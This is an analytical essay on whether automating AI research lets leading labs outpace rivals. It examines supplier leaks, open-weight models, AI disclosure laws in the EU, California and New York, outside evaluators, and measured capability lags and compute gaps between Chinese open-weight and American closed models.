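Microsoft had contractual rights to the confidential research methods of OpenAI, one of its customers. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept those rights until 2030 or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. The rights included models meant only for internal use, so OpenAI could not have kept an automated researcher's methods from Microsoft just by keeping the model internal.

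Data firms may carry the most useful knowledge. They pay people to write and grade examples, and they build practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent attempts tasks and a program scores the results. A laboratory that orders an environment has to explain what it wants its model to do and often where the current model fails. The supplier can then build something similar for another laboratory within weeks. If most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, as one researcher cited by Cunningham and colleagues argues, these suppliers hold much of what a follower needs.

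AI companies take the risk of leaks through suppliers seriously. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with it. Meta's competitors feared that Scale would expose their research priorities. Later that month, Business Insider reported that Scale had kept confidential material from several customers in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Neither report shows that a competitor used information obtained through Scale.

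A laboratory can demand exclusive rights to a dataset and forbid the supplier from discussing the project. These terms protect files better than know-how, because people who have built one successful environment will use what they learned when they build the next, even if they copy nothing.

Automation could narrow this channel. Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI systems could help design future practice environments. If a leader's agents built all of its environments, the leader would no longer have to tell a supplier which tasks are difficult for its models. The leader would probably still need other companies to make its chips.

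### Open-weight models as a base

A follower can run an open-weight model on its own machines. The developer can't then withdraw the model, and no other company can see the follower's code or block its questions about AI research. The follower can also retrain the model, as DeepSeek did with Alibaba's, and use the model's full output probabilities and reasoning for distillation.

An open-weight release discloses the model's architecture, because nobody could run the weights without it. Many developers also publish a technical report, as DeepSeek did for R1. Few release the training data, but Olmo 3 came with its data and code, so a follower can study how its developers built the model as well as use it.

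A follower that starts from an open-weight model doesn't have to pay for the initial training. It also avoids some of the experiments that the developer needed to find a good design, but it still has to run experiments to improve on that design. If OpenAI's spending in 2024 is typical, those experiments take far more compute than the final training run.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so a follower that relies on them starts from behind. Shlegeris thinks open-weight developers probably relied heavily on distillation from closed models. If so, a leader that kept its best model internal would also slow progress on open-weight models.

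Developers can stop releasing new weights too. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay arguing for open release, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, according to Epoch AI. Meta then said it would eventually offer open versions, and in August it released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer. Epoch AI also saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. Baidu, by contrast, abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1.

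If every developer stopped, followers would keep the models they already had, but at the recent pace of progress those models would fall another 15 points behind each year. Followers could slow this by making their own improvements to the models.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

Laws on advanced AI require companies to report mainly on risks and to send the most sensitive reports to regulators. Kwon and Casper compare the EU's AI Act and its code of practice with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

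| Document | Jurisdiction | Required for models used only internally? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed model report | EU | Generally not | Regulators |
| Safety framework | EU | Yes, if the Act applies | Regulators |
| Safety framework | California, New York | Yes, covering risks from internal use | The public |
| Transparency report | California, New York | No, only when others get access | The public |
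| Quarterly summary of risks from internal use | California, New York | Yes | Regulators, in confidence |
| Serious incident report | All three | Yes, if the law applies | Regulators |

A competitor can read the American safety frameworks, but these describe how a company assesses risk, not how it trains its models. The quarterly summaries would interest a competitor more because they cover models that nobody outside the company can use. Even regulators receive only the summaries, without the underlying test data, and neither state law gives regulators a way to check the summaries' accuracy. Both laws let officials share reports with other parts of government, but that doesn't give competitors access to them.

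Both state laws also require companies to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Neither defines the word, so a company could argue that a model its researchers use every day is still in development.

It is less certain whether the EU's AI Act covers internal models. The Act applies to AI systems put into service for a company's "own use", but exempts those developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that using a model to speed up commercial AI development should not qualify for the exemption. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) treats the question as open. An automated researcher is a particularly difficult case because its purpose is research.

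A U.S. federal bill introduced in 2025 would go much further, allowing the Department of Energy to demand a developer's code, training data and weights. Competitors still wouldn't see this material, but a government store of several companies' weights would be an attractive target for spies. The bill would ban deploying a model that doesn't comply, but the ban would not apply to a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper also point out that officials would first have to know the company had something worth requesting.

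### What outside evaluators could pass on

Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can learn much more than regulators learn from summaries. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see internal models long before release. If the same organisation worked at both companies, its staff would know things about each that the other would like to know.

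Published evaluations might reveal little to a competitor. Anthropic, for example, removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of the company before publication. But evaluators remember what they have seen and may later join another AI company. A laboratory can restrict what they share by contract, but it would struggle to separate secrets from experience, as it does with its own former researchers.

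Companies could publish more without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast laboratories' algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A follower could use these numbers to decide how many chips to give its agents, but would still have to find the advances itself.

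### Which routes could replace the most

The following order is a judgement, because nobody has measured these routes against one another.

| Rank | Route | What it could replace | How fast | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The follower's own research, including rediscovery | Methods it would have learned from papers or new staff | Months, sometimes more than a year | Compute |
| 2 | Open-weight models | A base model, a teacher for distillation, a research assistant | Immediately after release | Quality, and developers' willingness to release |
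| 3 | Shared suppliers | Training data, practice environments, some engineering know-how | Weeks for data, years for chips | Contracts, and the leader's ability to make its own data |
| 4 | Legal disclosure and evaluators | Some proof of what is possible | Days for incidents, months for other reports | Confidentiality |

The follower's own research ranks first because it is the only way a company could match or pass a leader's unreleased model without the leader's help. Open-weight models would rank first for a company that could not afford to train a large model, because it would gain little from knowing the leader's method.

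The order could also change as automation advances. If agents become good at choosing experiments as well as running them, a follower with plenty of chips will depend less on the other routes, while one with few chips will depend more on developers that release their weights. Those developers may become less willing to release them once their models can do valuable research.

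## Whether rivals have fallen further behind so far

If automated research makes it harder for rivals to catch up, their lag should grow as leaders automate more of their work. It should grow most for companies that cannot easily hire the leaders' staff or hear news from friends who work there. Chinese companies are the clearest example. They also develop most of the best open-weight models, so measuring the lag between open-weight and closed models is the closest outsiders can come to testing this.

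### Measured lags

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index and a similar index for cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models carry out cyberattacks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results in July 2026. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares Chinese and American models in several fields. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a later model from Zhipu.

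| Measured by | Skills | Follower's models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
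| AISI | Cyber | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI did not state a lag for GLM-5.2. Six months is the time between its release and that of GPT-5.2, the model it matched.

These figures show no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew by one month. The average gap rose from about 7 points to 8, but the 90% confidence interval for the later figure runs from 7 to 11, so the true gap may not have changed. AISI found that the cyber lag had shrunk since 2025. Epoch AI's cyber figure from October is near the top of AISI's range, but it comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag grew again. By late November, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, had no newer figure for the general lag.

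The four-month figure also depends on a generous rule. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which no model was clearly better. To allow for chance, it recalculated the index on many random resamples of the test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, almost two points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November, but close enough that the rule may treat the two as level. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

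The size of the gap supports the longer figure. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gap is about seven months of progress (8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9). Open-weight developers were therefore probably six to eight months behind in the first half of 2026.

### How the choice of tests changes the answer

On the tests DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro matched models released about two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old.

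Two programming tests suggest why. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs in real software, V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A developer can train a model for a public test deliberately, or unintentionally because the questions are on the internet. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap if the testers use an outside provider that runs the open model badly. CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results.

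A lag of eight months can be a large capability gap. CAISI places models and tasks on one scale, where each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − capability) / 400))

V4 Pro had a capability of 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, had a capability of 1,260. On a task of difficulty 800, V4 Pro would succeed half the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time.

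A follower can also catch up in one skill while staying well behind in another. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But a week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The two institutes had run only a few tests.

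AISI warns that its cyber results can't be used to infer anything about other capabilities. None of these lags directly measures skill at AI research, which matters most here.

### How often the lead changes hands

Up to mid-2026, no leading company had pulled away from the others for long. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median model led for about seven weeks.

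That count probably overstates the competition between companies, because it seems to include cases where a developer replaced its own model, as OpenAI did when o3-pro replaced o3. A single company could produce the same count by replacing its own best model every seven weeks, without any rival catching up. But the lead also passed between companies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took it from OpenAI's o1 in March 2025, and OpenAI took it back with o3 in April.

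These companies have a lot of compute, and their researchers often move between them, so the argument predicts that automation would hurt them less than it hurts Chinese developers. The companies' frequent changes in rank are therefore weak evidence against the argument.

### Why these figures come too early

Most of the measurements describe the period before agents did much research. By Anthropic's own index, Claude began to lead a substantial share of the company's research only between February and August 2026. Epoch AI's general series ends in May, and the count of leads ends in about June. Work that agents did over the summer could show up in either measure only after it had resulted in a trained model and the company had released that model.

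Even a large effect would take months to show. If a leader's pace doubled from 14 points a year to 28 while its followers stayed at 14, the gap would grow by about 1.2 points a month. Starting from 8 points, the gap would take more than two and a half months to pass 11, the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval. If the leader also released each model three months after first using it, outsiders would see nothing unusual for more than five months. A doubling that began in August 2026 would then become visible in early 2027.

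The comparisons also leave out most unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because it includes the withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 (on sale) | Claude Mythos Preview (withheld) |
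|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (programming) | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| ExploitBench (attacking known software flaws) | 21% | 41% | 57% |

On PortBench, the withheld model was hardly better than one that OpenAI already sold. On ExploitBench, leaving out the withheld model would shrink GLM-5.2's measured gap from 36 percentage points to 19. The error from ignoring internal models therefore depends on the skill being tested and on what other companies sell.

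### Compute as a rival explanation

A shortage of compute could explain why followers are behind and might fall further behind, even if every catch-up channel stayed open. In 2025, MiniMax and Zhipu each had less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute. A follower can try to compensate by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods or training on the outputs of the leader's models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because a method that both adopt leaves the difference in compute unchanged.

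Epoch AI doubts that copying methods helps followers enough, partly because leaders also read followers' papers and hire their researchers. Distillation would probably make up for only part of a tenfold shortage.

A simple model shows how large a lag compute alone could cause. Suppose a follower learns every method on the day the leader does and differs only in how much compute it has. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently a company's methods use it. If capability depends only on effective compute, then:

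lag in years = log(compute shortage) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Dario Amodei estimates, and the leader's training compute grows 2.5-fold, its effective compute grows tenfold.

| Follower's compute shortage | Shortage if distillation makes its compute go four times as far | Lag without distillation | Lag with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
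| 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 12 months | 5 months |
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 16 months | 8 months |

With distillation, these lags are close to the ones that Epoch AI and CAISI measured, even though nobody in the example has a secret method. If the shortage doubled from tenfold to twentyfold, the lag would grow by more than three months, and an outsider could easily mistake that increase for the effect of secrecy.

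More compute does not always produce a better model, though. Epoch AI estimates, very speculatively, that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly an eighty-sixth as many, and scored slightly higher on the index. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. A company with a lot of compute can waste it, so a lag measured against a single competitor can be misleading.

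It is unclear whether the compute shortage has grown. In April 2026, Epoch AI tentatively judged that the overall compute gap had changed little and that this had kept the capability gap fairly stable, though its data on training runs showed the compute gap widening somewhat. It thought new American data centres and export controls on chips could widen the compute gap over the next few years, unless Chinese companies smuggle or rent enough chips. A lack of compute could therefore increase the lag in the same years that automation spreads.

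Anthropic's stronger defences against distillation, announced in October 2026, could also lengthen followers' lags from 2027 onwards, even if no further research were automated.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing information is when each company first used each model internally. If companies gave those dates to an outside evaluator, along with test scores from the same time, the evaluator could calculate the true lag between companies and see whether those with more automated research withhold their models for longer.

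If the lag between two companies with similar amounts of compute lengthened as the leader automated its research, a shortage of compute, the main rival explanation, could not be the cause. Testing the effect of inside contact requires a separate comparison, between a Chinese follower and an American one with no more compute. If the Chinese company fell behind faster, one likely reason would be the loss of channels that depend on personal contact. Another would be that the American company can buy models that Anthropic does not sell in China.

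An evaluator could also give the same private test to every participating company's best internal model. PortBench would work for programming, but AI research would need unpublished questions like those Kirgis and colleagues used. If followers rely on released products to learn that a skill is possible and to get answers to imitate, they should take longer to match a skill that nobody has released. If a lack of compute holds them back, whether the skill has been released should make little difference to how long they take.

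Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for research automation, and four of them would help here.

| Metric | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given test score | Whether followers are still learning the leader's methods |
| Number and seniority of AI researchers | Whether fewer people know the methods |
| How a company divides its compute between activities | Whether it is moving chips to its own agents |
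| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether chips are replacing staff, or the company has simply bought more chips |

The first metric, compute efficiency, would be the most useful for telling whether rivals have fallen behind because of secrecy or a shortage of compute. Suppose two companies each need 100 units of compute to reach a certain score. A year later the leader needs 25 units and the follower needs 50, so the follower has learned or invented only some of the improvements. If both needed 25 and the follower had still fallen further behind, a shortage of compute would be the more likely cause. Distillation would distort this comparison, because the follower's total leaves out the compute the leader used to train the teacher model.

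Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some of these metrics, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would not show the difference between a leader and its followers, so testing the argument would require each company's figures. In the meantime, Chan and colleagues think outsiders could start using public sources to estimate the number of researchers and how compute is divided.
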